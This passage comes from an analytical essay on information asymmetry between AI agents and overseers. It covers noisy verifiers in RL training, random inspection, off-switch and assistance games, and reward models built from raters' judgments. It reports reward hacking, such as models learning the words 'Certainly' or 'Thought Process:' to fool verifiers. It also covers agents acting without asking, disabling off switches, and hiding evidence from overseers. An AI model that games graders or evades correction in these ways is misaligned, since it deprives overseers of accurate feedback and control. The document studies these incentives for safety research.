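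This protection depends on what the agent can see. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces the single uninformed player with a series of short-lived players, much as a developer might replace an agent after every round. The theorem still holds if each newcomer sees all past actions perfectly, but if they see them imperfectly, the informed player can sometimes get more than it could against one long-lived opponent. The theorem also assumes that both sides care about their long-run average payoff. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) shows that the informed player can still guarantee cav u under a wider class of long-run payoffs, but in some games with other payoffs the uninformed player may be unable to limit it to that amount.

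### When knowing more hurts

The overseer does not lose by knowing the state in any of these games, and in a zero-sum game it never can. The value of a zero-sum game to a player is the most the player can guarantee against any opponent. A player can always ignore extra information, so having it cannot lower that guarantee. A theorem by the economist Marcin Pęski, which *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* extends, gives the exact condition for a change in information to help a player in every zero-sum game. When the players' signals are independent of each other given the state, the condition is that the player's own signal is at least as informative as before, in Blackwell's sense, and the opponent's is no more informative.

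Outside zero-sum games, a player's payoff depends on how others respond, not only on what the player can guarantee. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* illustrates this with two people who guess the colour of a card, the second after hearing the first. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player names the colour the first did not, and each expects $3. When both know it, both name the true colour and get $2 each.

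Informing the first player alone has the same effect, provided the second player knows about it. The second player then expects the first to name the true colour, and copies it. The first player would like to promise to guess at random, but has no reason to keep the promise once they know the colour. If the second player did not suspect that the first was informed, the first would name the true colour, the second would name the opposite, and the first would collect $6 every time.

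Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, disputes the idea that information can have negative value. The usual examples compare the equilibria of two different games, one in which everybody knows that a player is ignorant and another in which everybody knows that the player is informed. Neyman argues for placing both situations inside one larger game, so that only that player's information changes, and proves that the player is then no worse off for being informed. The harm in the usual examples therefore comes from the other players knowing that the player is informed. This harm can still arise in training, because agents often have good reason to believe that their overseer is better informed.

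Information can also prevent bargains. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 paper on the private and social value of information. Suppose hail is going to ruin one of two farmers' crops, each worth 10 units, and neither knows whose. They agree to share what is left, so each is sure of 5. If, before they agree, a forecaster announces which field the hail will hit, the lucky farmer refuses to share. The bargain also fails if only one farmer has the forecast and the other knows this, because the informed farmer would offer to share only when expecting to lose, so the other would refuse.

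Someone outside the game can exploit such effects. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, analyse an outsider, the "maven", who knows something relevant to the players. They value his information by the outcomes he can make the only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players. In the card game, a maven who knows the colour could cost each player a dollar by openly telling the first player.

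The less informed party sometimes gains from the asymmetry. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) discusses two firms that make the same product. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If neither firm sees the other's output before choosing its own, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first's output before choosing, the first makes 6 units. The second firm's best choice is then to make 3, so it earns 9 while the first earns 18. The first firm wants its output to be seen because the second will respond to a large output by cutting its own. In matching pennies, by contrast, a player who sees the other's move wins every time.

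Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that in almost every game, including zero-sum games, some small change reduces a player's information yet raises their payoff. This does not contradict the rule for zero-sum games, because the two results compare information differently. Bertschinger and colleagues measure it by a single number, such as mutual information, so a change can remove many bits about something unimportant and add a few about something that matters, as in Tuisov's choice between two facts. The zero-sum rule concerns signals that are better in Blackwell's sense, and such a trade cannot make a signal worse in that sense.

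The simplest case in which an agent can gain is when it shares the overseer's goals. If both want the plan to be as valuable as possible and the overseer chooses it, the agent can expect 9.2 without ever learning the state. When their goals are neither fully shared nor strictly opposed, the effect of the overseer's information can vary widely. Borm (1988) studied two-person conflicts in which a chance event determines the payoffs and one player receives some kind of information about it. He showed that the informed and uninformed players can rank the possible kinds of information in any way that the definitions do not rule out, so the uninformed player may prefer an opponent who knows more.

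## What if the private information is only noise?

Noise is independent of how good any plan is. If its effect on the grades also averages zero for every plan, it doesn't change the grade the agent expects for any plan. Suppose an overseer who sees the state starts from each plan's actual value, then tosses a coin and adds 3 units for heads or subtracts 3 for tails. The expected grades for plans A, B and C are still 6, 4.4 and 7, so the agent should still choose C.

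### What noise costs a learner

Noise does cost something if the agent has to learn the expected grades from experience. Suppose it collects n grades for A and n for C, and compares the two averages. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance is likely to move it, is the square root of the two variances' sum divided by n. For the true gap to be two standard errors wide, the agent needs

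n = 4 × (variance of A's grades + variance of C's grades) / gap²

grades for each plan. The gap here is 1.

| Standard deviation of added noise | Variance of A's grades | Variance of C's grades | Grades needed per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0 | 96 |
| 3 | 33 | 9 | 168 |
| 6 | 60 | 36 | 384 |

The agent needs 96 grades per plan even when the overseer adds no noise. Plan A gets a 10 in one state and a 0 in the other, and because the agent can't see the state, this variation looks like noise to it. An overseer who didn't know the state would give A a 6 and C a 7 every time, so the agent would need only one grade for each to compare them. An overseer's knowledge can therefore slow a learner down without changing what it should eventually learn.

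The added noise is easy to remove. If the overseer reveals the result of the coin toss after each grade, the agent can subtract its effect and again needs only 96 grades. The agent also needs only 96 grades if the overseer grades A and C together and uses one toss for both, because the noise then cancels in the comparison.

### When noise changes the choice

Noise can mislead the agent if the noise's average depends on the action. Suppose the overseer tosses a coin and, on heads, adds 4 units to the grade of any plan that comes with a chart. If only plan A has a chart, its expected grade rises from 6 to 8, and the agent chooses it even if it never sees the coin.

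If the noise averages zero but is larger for some actions than for others, the choice stays the same as long as the reward is linear in the grade. The choice can change if the reward is the square of the grade. An overseer who knows only what the agent knows would give a reward of 36 for plan A and 49 for plan C. Noise with a standard deviation of 4 adds its variance, 16, to the expected square. If it affects only plan A, A's expected reward becomes 52 and the agent switches to A.

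Noise can also mislead an agent that picks the highest of many grades. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize most. Suppose the agent compares plan C, worth 7, with ten versions of a weaker plan, each worth 5, and gets one grade for each. C's grade is exact, while the others have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the ten noisy grades averages about 9.6, and the agent picks a weaker plan about 95 per cent of the time. If it averaged 100 grades for each version, it would almost never make this mistake. The averaging argument assumes that the agent maximises its expected grade, and such an agent would discount a single high grade from a noisy source.

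### Training with unreliable verifiers

Recent experiments with language models test how much noise a learner can tolerate. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier (a program or a second model) checks each answer and gives a reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an imperfect verifier by its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects.

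If these rates are the same for all wrong answers and all right ones, a wrong answer earns the false positive rate on average, and a right answer earns one minus the false negative rate. The difference is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

Right answers earn more on average whenever J is above zero, but the difference is harder to detect when J is smaller. If the verifier reverses 20 per cent of its verdicts, then by the formula for n, telling a right answer from a wrong one takes about 4 verdicts on each. It takes 48 on each at 40 per cent and 198 at 45 per cent, and no number is enough at 50 per cent.

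In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed the usual training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In their mathematical model, accuracy rises towards 100 per cent if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and falls towards zero if J is negative. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems while randomly reversing some of the verifier's verdicts. They ran each setting five times and tested the trained models on 594 other problems, of which the untrained model solved about 12.8 per cent.

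| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

The direction of learning matches the prediction, although false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects the "rate" of learning but not its "fate". The experiment doesn't establish the claim about fate, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

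*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) instead concludes that a model trained on noisy rewards improves on its starting point but ends up strictly worse than one trained on clean rewards. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace much of this disagreement to the training set-up. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and Rad and colleagues' own equations imply that training then stops at a point that depends on J. A penalty of fixed strength holds the model back more when the reward signal is weaker, so more training will not necessarily close the gap.

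### Errors that come in groups

J does not account for how errors cluster. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and reversed test results in four patterns. When they reversed the results for a whole group of answers with probability p, the average training signal kept its direction but was multiplied by 1 − 2p. With p up to 20 per cent, the trained model's average score on 90 other problems was within 1 percentage point of the 89.0 achieved without reversals. At 30 per cent it was about 2 points lower, and at 40 per cent it dropped substantially. Each setting had only three to six runs, so the loss at 20 per cent could be as large as 2.9 points.

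Reversing results for individual answers did more damage than reversing them for whole groups at the same rate. At 10 per cent, the best score was about 86 with individual reversals and 89 with whole-group reversals, compared with 90 for clean training. The expected rewards are the same in both cases, but GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. This makes the training signal a nonlinear function of the rewards, so its average can differ between the two cases.

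Tolerance of noise also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30 per cent, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, so the evidence may understate the harm from noise.

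Qwen models can improve even when the reward is pure noise. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Some researchers think a detail of the training algorithm amplifies habits the model already has. Others think the model had already seen the test problems, and still others think any sufficiently strong model can benefit. Under each explanation, the gain comes from something other than the information in the rewards.

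### Wrong answer keys

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that earlier claims of robustness to noise relied on data that was less noisy than it seemed. One widely used set of "incorrect" answers to mathematics problems came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's supposed mistakes. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 per cent of these answers were correct, removed them and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. Even with 10 per cent wrong answers, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average, and they found no level of noise that was harmless.

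They also tested errors made by people. They found and corrected faults in 372 of a sample of 600 exercises in translating questions into database queries. Five models trained on the original sample were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected sample.

Unlike a coin toss, a wrong answer key is wrong in the same way every time the agent meets the question. It rewards one wrong answer, so more grades for the same question only make the agent more confident in the mistake. This bias depends on the action, and it is worse when the model already tends to give that wrong answer. Zhu and Kang's model earned 149 per cent more reward when trained on wrong answers than on correct ones, because it was rewarded for errors it already tended to make.

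*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) complicates this account. They also replaced correct answers with the model's most common wrong ones, yet most of their models stayed close to the clean result with up to 30 per cent wrong answers. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains up to 70 per cent, while Llama models got worse at 50 per cent and above. Part of the difference between the two studies may be wording, since a drop of two or three points can be called either "close" or "measurable". Rahman and colleagues also found that a small Llama model improved even with 70 per cent wrong answers if it was first trained further on mathematical text and worked reasoning.

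A developer who knows the error rates can correct for random errors. Subtracting the false positive rate from each reward and dividing by J makes the average reward correct, although dividing by a small J magnifies the remaining noise. Cai and colleagues also tested a correction that needs only the false negative rate, which they estimated by sending some rejected answers to another verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that this second correction raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2 per cent in a test where the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats. Zhu and Kang applied it to wrong answer keys and found no consistent gain, even with the true error rates.

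### Errors the agent can learn to trigger

Verifier errors do the most harm when the agent can cause them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning, but the results were very different when the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word.

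When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but its accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent, according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 85.6 per cent with a clean verifier. When the word was "python", the model began writing code and making up the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often answers containing the word were correct before training. Rewarding a habit that goes with correct answers removes the incentive to improve, but if the habit goes with wrong answers, the model learns to give wrong answers. Words that were rare at first and went with wrong answers usually faded from the model's answers before they could lower its accuracy.

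The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or too low caused a plateau. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept errors on one side only, it made fewer mistakes at the start but did more harm, because the errors now all pushed the model in the same direction. Systematic rejections were less harmful. A verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English delayed learning until Qwen switched to Chinese and the other model, OLMo, started repeating certain English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

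Gupta and Joshi describe the same failure occurring without planted errors. One language model used as a judge tended to accept answers that only began like reasoning, and 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". The trained model had no access to the judge's workings and only had to produce the phrase often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Private and public coins

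An overseer can also use randomness to check a claim that they could not check alone. In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a well-known example, in which an agent proves to an overseer that two graphs are not isomorphic. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. The agent here is the more capable party, with unlimited computing power, and the overseer's only advantage is a coin flip that the agent cannot see.

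1. The overseer secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, relabels its points at random and shows the agent the result.
2. The agent says which of the two graphs it came from.
3. If the agent is wrong, the overseer rejects the claim. Otherwise they repeat the test with a new toss.

If the claim is true, the relabelled graph matches only one of the originals, so the agent can always answer correctly. If the claim is false, the relabelled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even an agent with unlimited computing power can't tell how the coin landed. It then has a 1 in 2 chance of passing each round and a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten rounds. An honest agent doesn't need to see the coin, but a dishonest one that could see it would pass every time.

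Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that any claim an agent can prove to an overseer with private coins also has a proof with public coins, which the agent sees as soon as they are flipped. The public version needs at most two extra rounds. To show that two graphs are not isomorphic, it relies on counting. Two non-isomorphic graphs have twice as many relabelled versions between them as two isomorphic ones do, after a correction for symmetrical graphs. The overseer openly picks a target number and a random rule that assigns a number to every graph, then asks the agent for a relabelled version with the target number. The larger set is more likely to contain one, so over many repetitions an honest agent succeeds noticeably more often than a dishonest one can.

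The public coins work because the overseer tosses them after the agent has made its claim, so the agent can't choose a claim to suit them. But this version is harder for an honest agent, which has to search for a suitable graph instead of recognising one, and can fail a round through bad luck.

### Random inspection

The same principle lets an overseer deter cheating while checking only a few cases. Suppose cheating gains the agent g units, and the overseer detects it with probability d. An agent that escapes keeps the gain, while one that is caught forfeits it and pays a penalty P. Cheating has a negative expected value if dP is greater than (1 − d)g, or

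P > g × (1 − d)/d.

If cheating gains the agent 10 and is detected with probability 0.05, the penalty must exceed 190 to deter it. If the agent knew which cases the overseer would inspect, it could cheat safely in all the others, and no penalty would deter it there. The agent can know everything else, including the inspection rate and what counts as cheating, so deterrence does not require hidden grading criteria.

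In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders applies this idea to agents that know more about their own actions than the overseer does. He proposes finding any test that has some chance, however small, of detecting forbidden actions, and making the penalty inversely proportional to that chance. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the same advice for criminal punishment in 1789. In Saunders's main example, an agent writes an essay using a large library, and the overseer checks for plagiarism by comparing the essay with a random selection of the books. If the overseer checks 10 books out of 1,000 and the agent copied from one, the chance of detection is 1 per cent, and a penalty above 990 would deter an agent that gains 10 by copying.

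Saunders also sets out the proposal's weaknesses. It works as intended only if the agent knows which actions are forbidden. An agent that has not read the whole library might accidentally write something that resembles an existing book. To avoid the large penalty, it might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, even if the overseer would value the Shakespeare essay more. It would also have a reason to prefer actions whose faults would be hard to detect.

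The overseer also needs to know the probability of detection. If its estimate is too low, the penalty will be larger and will still deter known offences, but some of the excessive caution will remain. The test must also be able to expose every kind of forbidden action. Saunders considers showing the overseer random strings of text as possible hints about what the agent is hiding. For any deception, a large enough collection would contain a hint that exposes it, but the collection might also contain strings that persuade the overseer that a harmless action is forbidden.

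His proposal assumes that the agent understands the penalty, but an agent that learns by trial and error may not. Suppose the detection probability is 0.05, the gain is 10 and the penalty is 250. Cheating then has an expected value of −3, but its rewards have a variance of about 3,200. If honest work always yields 0, then by the formula for n, the agent needs about 1,430 trials each of cheating and honest work before the difference between their average rewards is two standard errors. Until the overseer first catches it, the agent gets 10 every time it cheats. If the detection probability is one in a million, training may well end before the agent is ever caught.

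## What if the private information is about what is good?

Noise doesn't change which plan is best, but an overseer may also have information that does, such as whether the user wants a short report or a thorough one. By the averaging argument, the agent should then choose the plan with the highest average value across everything the user might want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that such an agent can ignore its uncertainty, because it behaves as if the average of the possible goals were its only goal. But this holds only while the agent cannot learn more about what the user wants. An overseer who shares the agent's goal has good reason to help it learn.

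### Teaching a partner

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from how they behave. The classical version assumes that the person acts optimally, as if no one were learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models the problem as a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but at first only the human knows what earns it.

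Suppose an office worker files one document and then leaves a robot to file 100 more. She knows whether she wants them sorted by date or by client, but the robot considers both equally likely. Each document the robot sorts her way is worth 1 unit, and the rest are worth nothing. She can put her own document in a general tray, which is worth 1, or sort it, which is worth only 0.5 because it takes more effort. If she were working alone, she would use the tray. But if she uses it here, the robot learns nothing about her preference and has to guess, for an expected total of 1 + 50 = 51. If she sorts her document, the robot can copy her system, and the total is 0.5 + 100 = 100.5.

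Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that behaviour that is optimal in isolation is suboptimal in the cooperative game. In the best solutions, the human actively teaches and the robot actively learns. According to *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), the human has an incentive to behave informatively because this makes the robot more helpful, but the robot also has to interpret the behaviour as teaching. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found a much faster way to solve such games in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their method relies on the human knowing everything relevant. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human taught, and the robot achieved more for the human when it interpreted the human's behaviour as teaching.

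### Waiting for permission

An overseer can also help by stopping bad plans, without explaining anything. In the off-switch game, the agent has a plan whose value U only the overseer knows. The agent can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and wait for the overseer to either let it proceed or switch the agent off.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the agent waits, a rational overseer lets it proceed only when U is positive, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, waiting gains

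E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

which is 4 here. This is exactly what a lone decision maker would pay to learn whether U is positive. By waiting, the agent reaches the informed benchmark without having the overseer's information, so the information does it no harm and a good deal of good.

The agent gains from waiting only if the overseer's decision is related to U. If lightning switched the agent off 40 per cent of the time regardless of the plan's value, waiting would bring only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the agent would do better to protect itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent never loses by waiting for a rational overseer, and strictly gains whenever it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

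### Overseers who make mistakes

People are not perfectly rational, so suppose the overseer makes the right decision with probability s. Waiting is then worth 6s − 4(1 − s), or 10s − 4, which is more than 2 only if s is above 0.6. In this example, the agent should wait only if the overseer's probability of being right is higher than the agent's confidence that U is +10, so an agent that is 95 per cent sure should wait only for an overseer who is right more than 95 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

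They also give a formula for an agent whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × r − |μ| × c.

r measures how strongly the overseer's approval rises with the plan's value, and c is the probability that the overseer overrules what the agent would have done alone. The first term is what the agent gains because overruling carries information. The second is what it would lose if overruling happened at random, as with the lightning. The gain grows with the agent's uncertainty and disappears if the overseer's approval is unrelated to U.

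*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result when the robot has to estimate the human's utilities from a preference the human communicates. The robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational. With a boundedly rational human, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then uncertainty may not be enough.

Making the agent as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how an agent that is too certain overrides an irrational human, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the agent had more actions to choose from.

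### Costly questions and goals that differ

The off-switch game also assumes that the agent loses nothing by asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites Freedman and Gleave (2022) as showing that the main results need this assumption. In the example, waiting gains 4 units when the agent gives the good outcome a probability of 0.6, but only 0.5 units at a probability of 0.95. If taking up the overseer's attention loses 1 unit, the more confident agent should act without asking.

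This is the right decision if the confidence is justified. But suppose the agent believes the probability is 0.95 when it is actually 0.6. Acting is then worth 2, while waiting would be worth 6 − 1 = 5. The overconfident agent acts anyway, which yields 3 units less than waiting and prevents the overseer from correcting the mistake.

In this example, it matters less whether the agent shares the overseer's goal exactly. Suppose a flaw in the reward gives the agent 3 extra units for carrying out the plan. It then values the two outcomes at +13 and −7. It expects 5 from acting and 7.8 from waiting, so it still waits. With 12 extra units, the outcomes become +22 and +2, and it expects 14 from acting and 13.2 from waiting, so it acts. The agent's choice changes at 10 extra units, where it no longer sees the bad outcome as something to avoid. Below that point, the flaw weakens the incentive to wait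 but doesn't remove it.

The incentive also depends on the overseer being the agent's only source of information about U, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that could disable the switch, investigate U itself and then decide would also expect 6, if its investigation was perfect and used no resources.

### When each party knows something different

In the original game, the overseer knows everything the agent knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and let the agent and the overseer each see only part of the state. The two still share a goal, and asking still carries no penalty. The agent's observations are redundant if they reveal nothing about the state beyond what the overseer's observations reveal. Garber and colleagues prove that when the agent's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the agent always waits. This holds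 even if the overseer doesn't know the whole state or exactly what the agent saw. If instead the overseer's observations are redundant, the agent never needs to wait.

When neither party's observations are redundant, always waiting can be a mistake even if the overseer is perfectly rational. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent for help deleting some files. The user knows which operating system version is running, and the agent knows whether the available code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

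| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running it is worth an average of −1 on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so she approves it only on version 2.0. The expected value is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

But both of her decisions about legacy code are wrong, since she refuses it where it would have worked and approves it where it fails. The agent does better to run legacy code without asking and to wait only with modern code, where her decisions are right. This raises the expected value to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 7/4, which is the most any pair of strategies can achieve in this game.

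An agent that never consulted the user could expect only 1/2, by running legacy code. If the agent and the user could pool what they know, they would run only the two combinations with positive values and expect 2. To achieve this, the agent would only need to send one message identifying the type of code and then always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, always waiting is optimal again if the agent can pass on everything it has observed.

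### More information, less deference

Garber and colleagues show that an agent can defer less as the overseer learns more, although these results suggest that it will defer more. One variant of the example has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, X and Y.

| Operating system | Value of running type X | Value of running type Y |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
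| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user sees only the first digit of the version number. She refuses on both kinds of version 1, because running the code on them is worth −0.75 on average, and approves on version 2.0. The agent should always wait, which gives an expected value of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now suppose the overseer sees the full version number. With type Y, she can refuse version 1.0 and approve the other two, which is right every time. But if the agent also waits with type X, she will make the same decisions, allowing a loss of 2 on version 1.1 and forgoing a gain of 1 on version 1.0. The agent should therefore run type X without asking, which gives an expected value of 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always waited. Giving the overseer more information has made the agent defer less, and both are better off by the measure they share.

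Giving the agent less information can also make it defer less. In another of the paper's examples, an agent fixes bugs for a programmer whose skill it doesn't know. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it defers to the programmer when there are few or some. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it defers only when there are few, and the expected value falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

Letting an agent send messages can make it defer less if it has too few messages to choose from. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the agent can observe three different things. When it can't send messages, it always waits. With two possible messages, it does best to report two of the observations and act without asking on the third, which may be by far the most common. With three messages, it can report every observation and always wait.

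In each of these games, the agent chooses not to wait only when this raises the shared payoff. Garber and colleagues still see reason for concern, because a payoff function may not represent everything the human cares about. They also assume that the two parties coordinate perfectly. An overseer with more information can do worse if they ignore what the agent reveals by waiting.

The agent may even have a reason to withhold evidence from the overseer. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study an agent that shares the overseer's goals and can make the overseer's observations less informative. They prove that an optimal agent must sometimes do this, because its choice of what to hide can signal something more important that it knows. An agent that only collects grades from a better-informed overseer with the same prior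 has no such reason, because it has nothing to tell the overseer.

Emmons and colleagues also find that an agent may hide information to test what the overseer wants, if the overseer chooses whatever brings the best immediate result. This incentive disappears if the overseer can state their preferences directly. An agent may also hide information to make a decision easier for an overseer who would make more mistakes with all the facts. In their experiments, agents with more private information had a stronger incentive to interfere in this way, although interfering also destroyed useful evidence.

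### A request for help that changes nothing

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model oversight with a penalty for each interruption. The agent chooses to act or ask, and the human chooses to trust or oversee it but can intervene only if the agent asks. Under certain conditions on their incentives, any increase in autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the human, even if their goals differ. Overman and Bayati also trained two 30-billion-parameter language models to play the two roles in tasks using software tools, which reduced safety violations.

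Neither side has private information in that game, but in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), both do. The human knows how much each outcome is worth to her, and the agent knows how likely its proposed action is to bring about each outcome, so working out the action's value requires both pieces of information.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors can detect a broken shelf bracket that the human operator cannot see. If the bracket is broken, the grab has a 70 per cent chance of toppling the stack, which the operator values at −1,000, and a 20 per cent chance of dropping the item, which the operator values at −700, so the expected value is −840. If the bracket is sound, the expected value is +430.

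The operator believes that 30 per cent of such proposals are hazardous, so she values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. She would stop it only if she put the probability of a hazard above 0.34. Suppose the robot detects a broken bracket and could ask for help, which would lower the payoff by 100. If the operator doesn't treat the request as evidence, she still values the grab at +49 and lets it proceed. The robot can foresee this, so it doesn't ask, and the grab goes ahead with an expected value of −840.

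Now suppose both understand that the robot asks only when it detects a hazard. A request then tells the operator that the grab is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot cannot be sure of this, since it gives only a 50 per cent chance to her being someone who would mind the hazard enough to stop. Before anyone knows the state of the shelf, the arrangement is worth

0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

more than always going ahead. Asking pays whenever the chance that the operator minds is above 100/840, or about 0.12, however rare the hazards are. Rarer hazards reduce only the total gain.

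The arrangement can still produce a gain if the robot raises some false alarms. Each one subtracts 100 for the request and carries an even chance of losing the 430 that a safe grab would have brought. The gain of 96 would disappear if the robot asked in 44 per cent of the safe cases as well as in all the hazardous ones. The operator would keep responding until the robot asked in about 84 per cent of the safe cases. Above that rate, a request would be too weak a sign of danger to change her mind.

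Tong also considers repeated rounds in which the operator at first ignores requests. She can learn from an accident. A hazardous grab has a 90 per cent chance of toppling the stack or dropping the item, and a safe one never does either, so she will probably recognise the hazard after one attempt. She can also learn from a request that she ignored. The robot loses 100 and the grab goes ahead, but by the next round she has understood what the request meant. Tong shows that making such a request can be better than always acting without asking, but leaves open whether it is better than letting her learn from the accident.

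### Raters whose reasons are hidden

The overseers in these games deal with one decision at a time, but a chatbot's reward model has to combine thousands of judgments from many raters. The reward model isn't given the context behind a judgment, which may be who the rater is, which instructions they followed, or something about the case that only they knew.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit if an answer mentions the grant, and the other 20 per cent gain 20. Mentioning it is then worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 on average, so an agent that doesn't know who is asking should mention it. But users prefer the answer without the grant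 in 80 per cent of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out, and the expected value drops to 0.

If the chatbot could tell which students needed aid, it would mention the grant only to them, for an expected value of 4. Not knowing who is asking therefore lowers the expected value by only 0.8 units, while learning from comparisons lowers it by 3.2. For a chatbot that already mentions the grant to everyone, asking students about their circumstances would be worthwhile only if the burden of asking were less than 0.8 units.

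The reward model does average over the raters' reasons, as the averaging argument requires, but it averages ranks when it should average values. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ranking answers by their Borda count is equivalent to replacing each answer's value to a rater with its percentile rank among all the answers that rater could compare, and then averaging the ranks. A large benefit to a few people therefore counts for little more than a small one. They note that this can also be an advantage, since giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

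Averaging ranks also gives raters a reason to misreport. A student who needs the grant could raise the average rank of the answer that mentions it by placing it above answers that are more useful to her. The office worker who sorted her document also acted differently than she would have alone, but she and the robot wanted the same result. Raters with different goals may each try to shift the reward model toward their own.

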